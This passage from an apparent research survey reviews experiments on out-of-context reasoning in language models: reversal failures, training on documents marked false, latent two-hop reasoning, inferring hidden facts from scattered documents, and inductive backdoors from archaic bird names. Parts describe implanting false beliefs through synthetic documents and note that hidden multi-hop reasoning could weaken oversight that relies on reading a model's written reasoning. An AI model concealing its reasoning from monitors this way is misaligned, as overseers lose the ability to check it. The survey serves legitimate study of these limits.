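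The gap has narrowed in large commercial models but not closed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete each fact in its original context, then asked about it directly and in reverse. Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about the facts it could complete. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason first, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

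These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 33% on celebrities' parents, because the questions differ and GPT-5 may have been trained on many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. They measure how much the reversal curse still lowers accuracy in practice, not whether a model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions in multiple-choice form, and the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it. But the result is also compatible with one-way storage, because a multiple-choice question puts the candidate names in the prompt. If the question is which of four bands played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model with only the forward fact, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, can start from each name and check which one leads to the club.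 Written reasoning may help for the same reason, if the model uses it to propose names and check them.

### Training on statements marked as false

*Negation Neglect: When models fail to learn negations in training*, added to Evans's list of posts in 2026, found that models trained on documents warning that a claim was false came to believe the claim. A reader would expect the warnings to prevent this, or even to make the models more certain that the claim was false.

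In earlier experiments, *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents that treated the facts as true. In some versions, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even when the notices were made more conspicuous. Another version used conversations instead of documents, labeled the facts as false, and told the model to pretend they were true. This also weakened belief only in the egregious falsehoods.

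The conversations are the least conclusive evidence, because a model that kept pretending after training would look much like one that believed the claim. The documents with notices do not have this problem, but the text after each notice asserts the claim at length, so the result may not hold for documents that deny the claim in every sentence.

The training loss may explain this. To predict such a document well, a network must make the claim's wording likely after the notice. It can make the claim likely only after the notice or likely everywhere, and both predict the document equally well. The model's existing knowledge discourages the second option when the claim is egregious, but very little discourages it when the claim is plausible. In the TechNews and BusinessNews experiment, by contrast, other training statements supported one source, so tracking reliability improved prediction.

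Storage cannot fully explain models' errors with negation, because they also make these errors when the negation is in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) notes that researchers have documented such errors for years. It traces part of how models process negation to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When a question contains a negation, the heads that support the original answer give less attention to that answer's tokens. Storage explains reversal failures better, since they disappear when the fact is in the prompt.

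### What the failures count for

As the argument from separate documents predicts, standard training does not create the backward link, which no term of the loss rewards. But the same argument fails for the chatbots, because GPT-3 often acted on their descriptions without any such reward. A missing reward is therefore a reason to expect failure, but the outcome also depends on how much the trained and tested predictions share inside the network.

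A fair count of the forecasts includes reversal as a success for the skeptics, and omitting it would make their argument look worse than it is. But the success was hardly a forecast, since Berglund and colleagues called the failure surprising and its discoverers were working on something else when they found it. Allen-Zhu and Li also overstated the limit by adding "period", as a left-to-right model's 50% score showed in 2026. The weaker claim, that models trained in the usual way mostly do not reverse what they learn, was correct for the models of 2023.

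## Joining two separately learned facts without writing the steps

A two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", requires a model to join two facts it learned separately. The model has to identify John Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. Models in 2024 easily answered such questions when they could first write that Lennon performed the song, but often failed when they had to answer immediately. Researchers call joining the facts without writing the intermediate step "latent reasoning".

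Joining two facts without writing the steps is difficult because a transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and information can move only from lower layers to higher ones. If the network stores the singer of *Imagine* in layer 20 and Lennon's marriage in layer 10, the pass has already gone through the layer that stores the marriage by the time it finds Lennon. Writing the steps removes this problem because once the model has written "John Lennon", the next pass starts from the bottom layer with that name as input.

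The 2023 chatbot experiment included a version of this test. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had built Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's chatbot. GPT-3 models sometimes succeeded, but their success varied too much between tasks to be conclusive. Tests on real facts had another weakness, because a model may have learned from a single web page that Ono married the singer of *Imagine*, without joining two facts.

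### Two invented facts in separate documents

*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used invented facts to rule out memorized answers. Each of its 693 chains joined two invented facts, one naming a person's spouse and the other naming the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data presented each fact as a question and answer in 30 wordings, and never put both facts of a chain in the same document.

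For 450 of the chains, the data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243 chains, the researchers included only the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 question-answer pairs.

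The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and answered most of the test questions when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, none of the four did better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as for a random city from the other test answers, so, as with reversed facts, there was no sign of partial knowledge.

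The missing reward described in the argument from separate documents explains only part of the failure here. Training did reward correct two-hop answers on 450 chains, but the models could earn that reward by memorizing the answers. Apparently they did so instead of learning a method that would work on new chains.

Two attempts to make the model join the facts internally also failed. In one, the researchers trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into higher ones, so that a single pass would reach the facts in the right order. Order could not have been the whole problem, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by chance. In the other, the researchers added a second training loss that rewarded the network for representing the spouse internally while it read the question. The network learned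 to do this for the training chains, but not for new ones.

### Shared documents and familiar facts

Llama 3 answered some two-hop questions without written steps when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because when "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in a document, ordinary training links the two names directly, and the model can skip the intermediate name, Hay. Llama 3 also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with those of ten other chains, but then it didn't need to retrieve them from its weights.

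The first version of the paper interpreted these results as a sign that language models lack a general ability to combine two facts without writing the steps, and suggested that the limit might be fundamental. It also reported tests of nine leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, on real facts that each model knew individually. Without written steps, the models scored zero in more than half of the question categories. The researchers suspected that successes in the other categories came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining. They argued, as Evans had in his 2023 talk, that such a limit could make models easier to oversee.

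They then added an experiment that changed their conclusion, and retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Following a design by Feng and colleagues, they invented only the first fact, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 could know the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from pretraining. They built 17 small datasets this way, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

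Llama 3 answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written steps. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so its score could not have exceeded about 65% even if it had joined the facts perfectly. No pretraining document could have linked the fictional Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, which rules out memorization. In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues therefore call language models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", reversing the first version's main claim, although none of the original measurements had changed. They warn that failures on invented facts may come from the artificial setup, and successes on real facts from memorization. They also advise people who rely on reading a model's written reasoning to test directly whether this catches misbehavior rather than infer it from two-hop questions.

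### Small models trained from scratch

As with the reversal curse, researchers also trained small networks from scratch to see whether they could learn to join facts. According to Balesni and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that the networks could learn this after about 50 passes through the data, but failed to join facts that were not in the two-hop training examples.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated that design with finer test categories from work by Ye and colleagues. Eight-layer networks learned facts made of arbitrary symbols. Training included every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. The table labels these facts "practiced" and gives the results for new two-hop questions.

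| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Rises to 100% long after the network has memorized the training questions |
| Not practiced | Practiced | Improves later still |
| Practiced | Not practiced | Stays near chance |
| Not practiced | Not practiced | Stays near chance |

The network began to join facts only when training continued after it had mastered its training questions, so a researcher who stopped at that point would have concluded that it could not. Longer training did not help when the network had not practiced combining the second fact with others, even though it knew that fact on its own.

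To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's internal state at the fifth layer, where the middle item of the chain becomes visible, with the state from a different fact that leads to the same item. Early in training, the swap usually ruined the answer. Later, the network could still answer correctly after the swap, and it did so more often as its accuracy on new questions rose. Joining facts thus seems to depend on the network representing an item the same way whichever fact led to it.

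The remaining failure occurs because the upper layers haven't learned to look up the second fact in a chain. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers have found the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Training the upper layers further on the facts they hadn't learned, presented as internal states and without any two-hop questions, greatly improved the results. A "looped" network runs its input through the same layers twice, so the weights that look up the first fact can also look up the second. This network succeeded in all four categories.

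*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this explanation by measuring how much information transformers of a given size can store. It found that transformers appear to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written steps, but not to answer them with written steps. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. As the chains got longer, the number of layers required grew linearly and the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

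Ordinary pretraining text provides little of this practice. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu pretrained models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each and gave them a very easy test. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more by stating whose birth year each of them shared, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Nearly every model scored within five points of the 33% expected from guessing among the three years, although all of them could repeat a stated birth year almost without error. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. Since the prompt contained all the facts, these models had trouble joining facts even when they didn't need to recall them from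 training.

### Recent large models on real facts

Larger models trained on far more text do better. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discarded any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models joined the facts in 80% of cases when the unnamed middle item was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year, as in a question about who hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

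The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built a harder set of questions, in which the intermediate answers are mostly numbers. In one two-hop question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. In a three-hop question, it must give the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. As Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 17% and 5%.

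Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 both improved when the prompt ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose to 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4's rose to 31% and 7%. GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

Filler tokens contain no hint of the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Each position still passes through the same number of layers, so filler does not let the model write down an intermediate result and read it back. An earlier post by Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, notes that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on a set of math problems. *Reading Between the Dots* studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and found organized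 computation at the filler positions. Transplanting the internal states at those positions from one problem to another swapped the answers.

Greenblatt took several precautions against false successes. The facts in each chain were unrelated, so few documents would contain the whole chain. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, and any text before the answer counted as an error. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge and badly worded questions can't explain the low scores.

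The Gemini figures are less certain than the others. Google does not let users turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked as wrong any response that included reasoning. The model may sometimes have reasoned without the service returning the text. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%, partly because Gemini still failed at four hops, where hidden reasoning should have helped. The Opus 4 scores do not have this problem, and 31% is far above what guessing would achieve.

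Another of his tests separates recall from joining. He gave Opus 4.5 lookup tables for every step, such as a list of physics laureates by year, and repeated the problem and the tables several times. The model then answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, along with more than 75% of four-hop questions. So for a model of this size, most of the difficulty is in retrieving one stored fact after another from its weights.

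These measurements also provide a check on a forecast from January 2023, when the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He set up two prediction market questions, to be settled by 2026. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. But a model can look up each of those numbers independently and then add them, so it doesn't need one to find the other.

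Gao's harder question, which does require a sequence of steps, asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt concludes that Gao was wrong on both questions. This is clear for the easier one, but for the harder one it depends on a single model's results, obtained with worked examples and filler in the prompt that the market's rules may not have allowed.

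A model that knows the separate facts may still fail to join them. Across the models tested in *Omanic* (2026), accuracy on multi-hop questions without written steps was only about 60%, even when a model had answered every component question correctly.

### Longer chains in 2026

In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on 24 prompts he had written (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*). He collected 540 answers from each model, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

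In four of the prompts, the model has to start from a city whose airport is named after an inventor, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. The prompts differ in how they identify the city, with each one less direct than the last.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
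| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. He describes the study as unsystematic. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the table is better evidence of the gap between the models than of the exact number of hops either can manage.

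He suspects that Astra reuses its layers, like the looped networks of Zhang and colleagues, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts within one pass. This would fit their results, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that the claim about Astra's design comes from a press report that may have misdescribed the method. He adds that a larger model can do more hidden computation without a loop. If Astra does use one, its scores don't show what an ordinary transformer can do by going through its layers once.

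### Why newly learned facts still fail to combine

The experiment with one familiar fact and Greenblatt's measurements showed that language models can sometimes join two separately learned facts without writing the steps. Greenblatt and Subramani used only facts from pretraining, so their scores do not contradict the narrower finding that models fine-tuned on two invented facts in separate documents do not join them. That finding comes from four models from 2024, however, and may not hold for current ones.

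Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the name that links the two facts. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in training makes the internal state that produces the name also start a second lookup. Writing out the steps avoids this problem because the name, once written, becomes an input.

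Results from the small networks suggest why one familiar fact makes such a difference. These networks could use a first fact that training had never combined with others, as long as it had combined the second. In the successful Llama 3 experiment, the invented fact about Hassan-Virtanen likewise came first, followed by the fact about Scala's creator, which pretraining may well have combined with many others. In the failed experiment, the birthplaces in the test chains had only appeared on their own. Feng and colleagues offer a related explanation, that pretraining builds "extractive structures" that let models use newly learned facts.

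This comparison is an inference from toy networks to a much larger model, and Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference. They do note that, unlike entities in ordinary text, each invented spouse appeared in exactly two facts and one two-hop question. Hay, for example, appeared only as Russ's spouse and as someone born in Showing, while a real programming language appears in pretraining as the answer to some questions and the subject of many others. Wang and colleagues had found that the balance between single facts and two-hop questions affects whether a network learns to join facts or memorizes the answers.

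## Inferring a hidden fact from many documents

In the experiments on chatbots, reversed facts and two-hop questions, the training documents stated every fact the model needed. *Connecting the Dots* left out the key fact. The researchers fine-tuned models on documents that each held a small piece of indirect evidence for it, then asked the models about it. They were concerned that developers might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave hints of it elsewhere, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures.

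### The definition and the baseline

The researchers define a task by a hidden value $z$ and two procedures that generate text from it. The procedure $\varphi_T$ writes the training documents, and $\varphi_E$ writes the test questions:

$$d_1, \ldots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The model sees the documents only during fine-tuning. The test questions must differ in form from the documents, and a model should do well on them only if it has learned $z$. Suppose $z$ is the fact that "City 50337" is Paris. A training document may give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney, while a test question may ask what people in City 50337 like to eat. To answer, the model needs both the hidden value and knowledge of French food from pretraining. Other questions, which the researchers call reflection evaluations, ask for $z$ directly. The researchers never trained a model on these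 questions, and they did not allow a chain of thought.

A correct answer can also come from habit, since a model might say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous. The untrained model is often a poor comparison because it refuses to answer questions about a code it has never seen. For most questions, the researchers therefore compared the model with itself on shuffled prompts. If there are $K$ hidden values, each with a question $q_i$ and a correct answer $a_i$, the comparison in its simplest form is:

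$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} p(a_i \mid q_i), \qquad \text{baseline} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(a_i \mid q_j)$$

A model that answers "Paris" to every question has a score equal to its baseline. If a model always gives one of the $K$ correct answers, its baseline is $1/K$, or one in five for five cities. A score above the baseline means that the model's answer depends on which code the question mentions, which it could only have learned from fine-tuning.

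The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five tasks.

| Task | Hidden fact | Content of one training document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which city a code stands for | The distance or direction between the coded city and another city | 25,225 |
| Coins | How biased a coin is | The result of one flip | 6,000 |
| Functions | The rule behind a made-up name | The output for one input, or a combination of functions | 96,000 |
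| Mixture of functions | Which two rules produce the data | Three inputs and outputs of one unnamed rule | 6,000 |
| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | 32,000 |

### Cities known only by their distances

A single distance places a city on a circle. Many places besides Paris are about 16,900 km from Sydney, so a model needs several distances to identify the city. The researchers gave random code numbers to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They used the distances from each to 500 cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They also randomly shifted every distance by up to 200 km, which kept the model from matching it to a figure memorized in pretraining.

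When asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. In a multiple-choice question about local food, they assigned the correct dish a 57% probability when the other four dishes came from neighboring countries, compared with 20% for guessing. The food question requires two hops, because the model must identify the country from the code before choosing a dish. As in the successful experiment on Scala's creator, the first fact was new and the second was familiar from pretraining.

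The setup helped the models in two ways. Every conversation began by stating that a GPS company encodes cities by number, which indicated that the code stood for a real city. The five cities were also very well known. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. GPT-3.5 was therefore combining the distances with a strong bias toward famous places, which determined its answer when the two conflicted.

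### How many coin flips it takes

In the coin task, each document was a few lines of Python code that flipped one of four coins, followed by the result. The coins had names such as KLS. Two were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the other half. In the hardest test question, the model had to say whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%.

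One flip says very little about this. Take a coin that favors heads, and suppose that both biases are equally likely at the start. After $n$ flips with $H$ heads, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(\text{bias } 0.8)}{P(\text{bias } 0.7)} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.7}\right)^{H}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.3}\right)^{n-H}$$

After one head, the odds of a 0.8 bias over a 0.7 bias are 8 to 7, so the probability of the 0.8 bias rises from 50% to 53%. After one tail instead, the odds are 2 to 3, and the probability falls from 50% to 40%. A person who guessed 0.8 after a head and 0.7 after a tail would be right 55% of the time.

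With more flips, the best method is to count the heads and choose 0.8 if the count reaches some cutoff $\tau$. The probability of a mistake is then:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H \geq \tau \mid 0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H < \tau \mid 0.8)$$

In 122 flips, a coin with bias 0.7 produces 85.4 heads on average, and a coin with bias 0.8 produces 97.6. The standard deviations are about 5.1 and 4.4, so a cutoff of 92 heads lies about 1.3 standard deviations from each average. For either coin, the count falls on the wrong side of the cutoff about 10% of the time. The researchers used exact probabilities to find that at least 122 flips are needed to bring the error rate below 10%, and that 200 flips bring it below 5%. No other method has a lower error rate with the same flips, so a model that is right 90% of the time must have drawn on at least 122 of them.

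Each coin appeared in 1,500 documents, and the models were trained on the whole dataset four times. This was more than enough evidence to estimate each coin's bias precisely, but a precise estimate reduced the training loss little more than a rough one. For a coin with bias 0.8, predicting heads with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8 raises the average loss by only 0.007 per flip.

All the models preferred the answer 0.8, including those trained on coins with a bias of 0.7, but the models trained on the 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had been trained on. Someone who asked a single model about a 0.7 coin would still usually get the wrong answer.

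However, this result is the strongest evidence of the five that training combines documents. The dataset contained only 120 distinct documents, and for each coin it included both the version that ended in heads and the version that ended in tails. The two biases differed only in how often each version appeared, so recalling a few documents would not have helped the model identify a coin's bias. Evans had argued in 2023 that only combination during training could explain a success with a hundred premises, and this result comes close to that case.

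The models also exaggerated the bias in their ordinary predictions, giving heads a probability above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, even though predicting exactly 80% would have minimized the loss. The researchers don't know the cause, but suspect either the models' earlier training on human feedback or an undisclosed part of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 could say which side a coin favored and place a sensible bet, but it could not tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did well on all of these.

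### Functions with names and without them

For the third task, the researchers gave random six-letter names to 19 simple functions, such as $x + 14$ and $x \bmod 2$. A typical document called one function on a whole number between −99 and 98 and showed the output. The models saw each combination of function and input about 13 times, so they could have predicted the outputs by memorizing a table. But when asked to define a function in Python, they correctly defined most of the simple ones, although no training document contained a definition. In a further experiment, the models defined functions with large constants, such as $x + 883$, so they had not merely recognized a few very common formulas.

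The models could also name an input that would produce a given output. The researchers suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because a model that has learned a simple rule can invert it with arithmetic learned in pretraining.

Combining functions was harder. Eight of the functions also appeared in documents that applied one function to the output of another or added two outputs. The researchers then tested the same operations on the other 11 functions. This was the only test that used a type of question the models had seen in training. The models beat the baseline by 20% on addition and subtraction, but by only 6% on applying one function to the output of another.

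Success varied between similar functions. The models correctly defined $x - 1$ about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define $x + 5$. They often answered $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not give the exact number.

The models studied by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues did not reliably put into words whatever calculation they used to predict a function's outputs. In the online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether a model's definition of a function agrees with its predictions. One of the researchers found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range and how often it defined the function correctly. One model trained on $1.75x$ scored 82% on such inputs, but its definitions included $2x$, $3.5x$ and $15.23x$.

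A name such as "City 50337" may help a model by signaling that there is something to learn and giving it something to attach the answer to. The mixture task therefore had no names. For each model, the researchers picked two functions, such as $x - 1$ and $3x$, from a list of five. Each document showed three inputs and their outputs for one of the two functions, so a model could not tell from any single document that there were two.

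The models learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly at picking the two functions from the list of five. They still beat the baseline, and they did better than the untrained model when asked how many functions there were. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans called this result "not that impressive" and said the experiment was meant to test the theory that a model needs a name for the hidden value. The result contradicted that theory, although the models may have tied what they learned to the format of the prompts.

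### Variables known only through their sums

The parity task used eight variables with random names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document reported whether a sum of some of the variables was odd or even. Knowing that the sum of several different variables is odd doesn't determine the value of any one of them, so a solver has to find values that satisfy many such equations at once. Computer scientists have long studied this as a hard learning problem.

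When asked for a variable's value, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average, compared with 50% for a guess. It could also use the values to work out, for example, which of two words a short program would print.

This result is weaker evidence that models combine documents than it appears. The researchers allowed a variable to appear more than once in a sum, and two copies of the same variable don't affect whether the sum is odd or even. For example, A + B + B + C + C is odd exactly when A is 1. Counting the possible draws shows that 18% of the five-term sums reveal the value of one variable this way, while no four-term or six-term sum does. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of the documents revealed a hidden value on their own. A model would still have to detect the cancellation and use the value in a new kind of question, but it might not need to combine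 documents.

The researchers repeated the parity task on two sizes of Llama 3. Both beat the baseline, so the success doesn't depend on a hidden feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The smaller Llama model was better at stating the values, and the larger one was better at using them in programs.

### The same documents in the prompt

A fine-tuned model might memorize the documents, then recall them and draw the conclusion only when asked. To see how plausible this was, the researchers put 10, 100 or 200 training documents into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked it the same questions.

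This in-context learning did worse on average than fine-tuning on every task. GPT-3.5 essentially failed with the cities, coins and parities, and beat the baseline only on the two function tasks. Using 200 documents instead of 10 made little or no difference. Too little evidence can't explain the in-context failure on the coins, because 200 flips are enough to tell the two biases apart with 95% confidence. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models probably learned the hidden values during training, because a model that can't infer a value from documents in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from documents it has to recall.

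The researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and made no special effort to improve the prompts, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning generally beats in-context learning. Fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 relevant documents, while GPT-3.5's context window limited the prompts to 200. The researchers also did not let the model reason in writing about the documents, for example by counting the heads. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better in context than GPT-3.5. The later GPT-4o also did better on the cities task, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

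### GPT-4 and the unreliability of the results

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except the 19 functions, which they left out because of the cost. On average, it did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, though it was no better at telling a bias of 0.7 from 0.8. In the city task, its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5, so some of its advantage may have come from learning the training task better. In the other three tasks, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but still answered the new questions better.

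This suggests that the ability improves with scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend, especially since OpenAI has not disclosed how they differ. The researchers chose the training settings using only GPT-3.5, so Evans thinks the comparison probably understates the improvement.

Treutlein and colleagues found that performance varied widely between training runs and depended on the wording of the prompts, especially in the mixture task. They doubted that the models of 2024 could make safety-relevant inferences of this kind, because those would be much more complex. However, they report that they did not have to search long for examples, and that basically every task they tried worked once they had adjusted its difficulty. The five published tasks are therefore not rare successes among many failures, although the researchers had picked problems they expected to work.

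### Whether fine-tuning only attaches a name to a known concept

In the same online discussion, Steven Byrnes objected that these results require much less than the word "reasoning" implies. He divided what happens inside the model into three stages.

1. The earliest layers read an expression such as "f(12)".
2. Slightly later layers enter a state that represents the idea of a particular function, such as $x - 176$.
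3. The remaining layers draw inferences from that idea and produce suitable output.

In Byrnes's account, the third stage exists before fine-tuning, which builds only the link from the first stage to the second. At the start, the name "f" slightly activates many ideas at random, and each update strengthens its link to the one that predicts the outputs. The training loss never rewards writing out the definition, but the model can do so because pretraining on code and math homework taught it to put such ideas into words. Byrnes did not think the name itself mattered, since in the mixture task any prompt in the right format could come to activate the idea.

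Evans agreed that such explanations were possible, but replied that models learn to predict the training data much more reliably than they learn to state the hidden value. If fine-tuning simply connected the name to an idea the model already had, a model that predicted well should also define the function well. The correlation of 0.16 supports Evans, as does the failure with $x + 5$, an idea GPT-3.5 surely had. A looser form of Byrnes's account could still be right. The name may become linked to a state that only resembles the known idea, or the model may predict partly from memorized outputs.

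In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans accepted that a model may come to represent "f" much as it would represent the written formula, and mentioned very preliminary evidence for this from a simpler task. Later work, including *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), looked for an explanation in steering vectors, which are fixed directions added to a model's internal activations. Evans also suggested training a model to handle a complicated function that it represents poorly, then testing whether it gets better at inferring that function from scattered examples. He added that a result can be surprising even when it has a possible explanation, because a model that could reach an answer in a certain way may not do so.

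The ability could matter for safety even if Byrnes is right that a model can infer only facts it can already represent. Such facts include new combinations of familiar ideas. Byrnes's example is "Gandalf as a Martian pirate", which a model can discuss even if no training document mentions it. A fact about a dangerous process that was removed from the training data might well be such a combination.

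Another commenter worried more about a further step, in which a model builds each inferred idea on the last until it has learned things that no person can identify. The five tasks barely tested this. In the closest test, the models had to apply one inferred function to the output of another, and they beat the baseline by only 6%.

### Later models and old bird names

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Jan Betley and colleagues, December 2025) provides evidence from a newer model and uses no code names. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 American bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who reused the dataset in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona after this training, and that the effect was much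 weaker in open-weight models.

An archaic name hints at an old source, so this inference requires combining less evidence than the coin task. But the model was not told that there was a hidden value to find, and the answers could also have come from someone who likes unusual birds. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets with unexpected effects in the paper by Betley and colleagues, including one made of city names.

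The weak effect in open models depended partly on the training data. Clarke and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an archaic name from a book. At most 10% of the models' later replies to Michael showed a 19th-century persona. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from users called James or Alice, answered with names from the same book that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma, and stayed low for other users.

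Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples, which contained no archaic names, worked by providing a contrast. When every bird question gets an archaic answer, a model can treat the old style as part of naming birds, which leaves its other answers unchanged. When other users get modern bird names, the model has to connect the old style with Michael. As with the repeated chatbot descriptions of 2023, a near-failure with one dataset did not show how much the model could learn from a better one.

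*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method, based on work by Betley and colleagues, that uses biographical facts that are each harmless but together suggest who a person is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) put up to 32 such facts about a historical figure into a prompt without giving the name. The more facts they included, the more often the model took on that person's identity. This is in-context learning, because the facts were in the prompt, where a person monitoring the model could read them, whereas the bird names appeared only in the training data.

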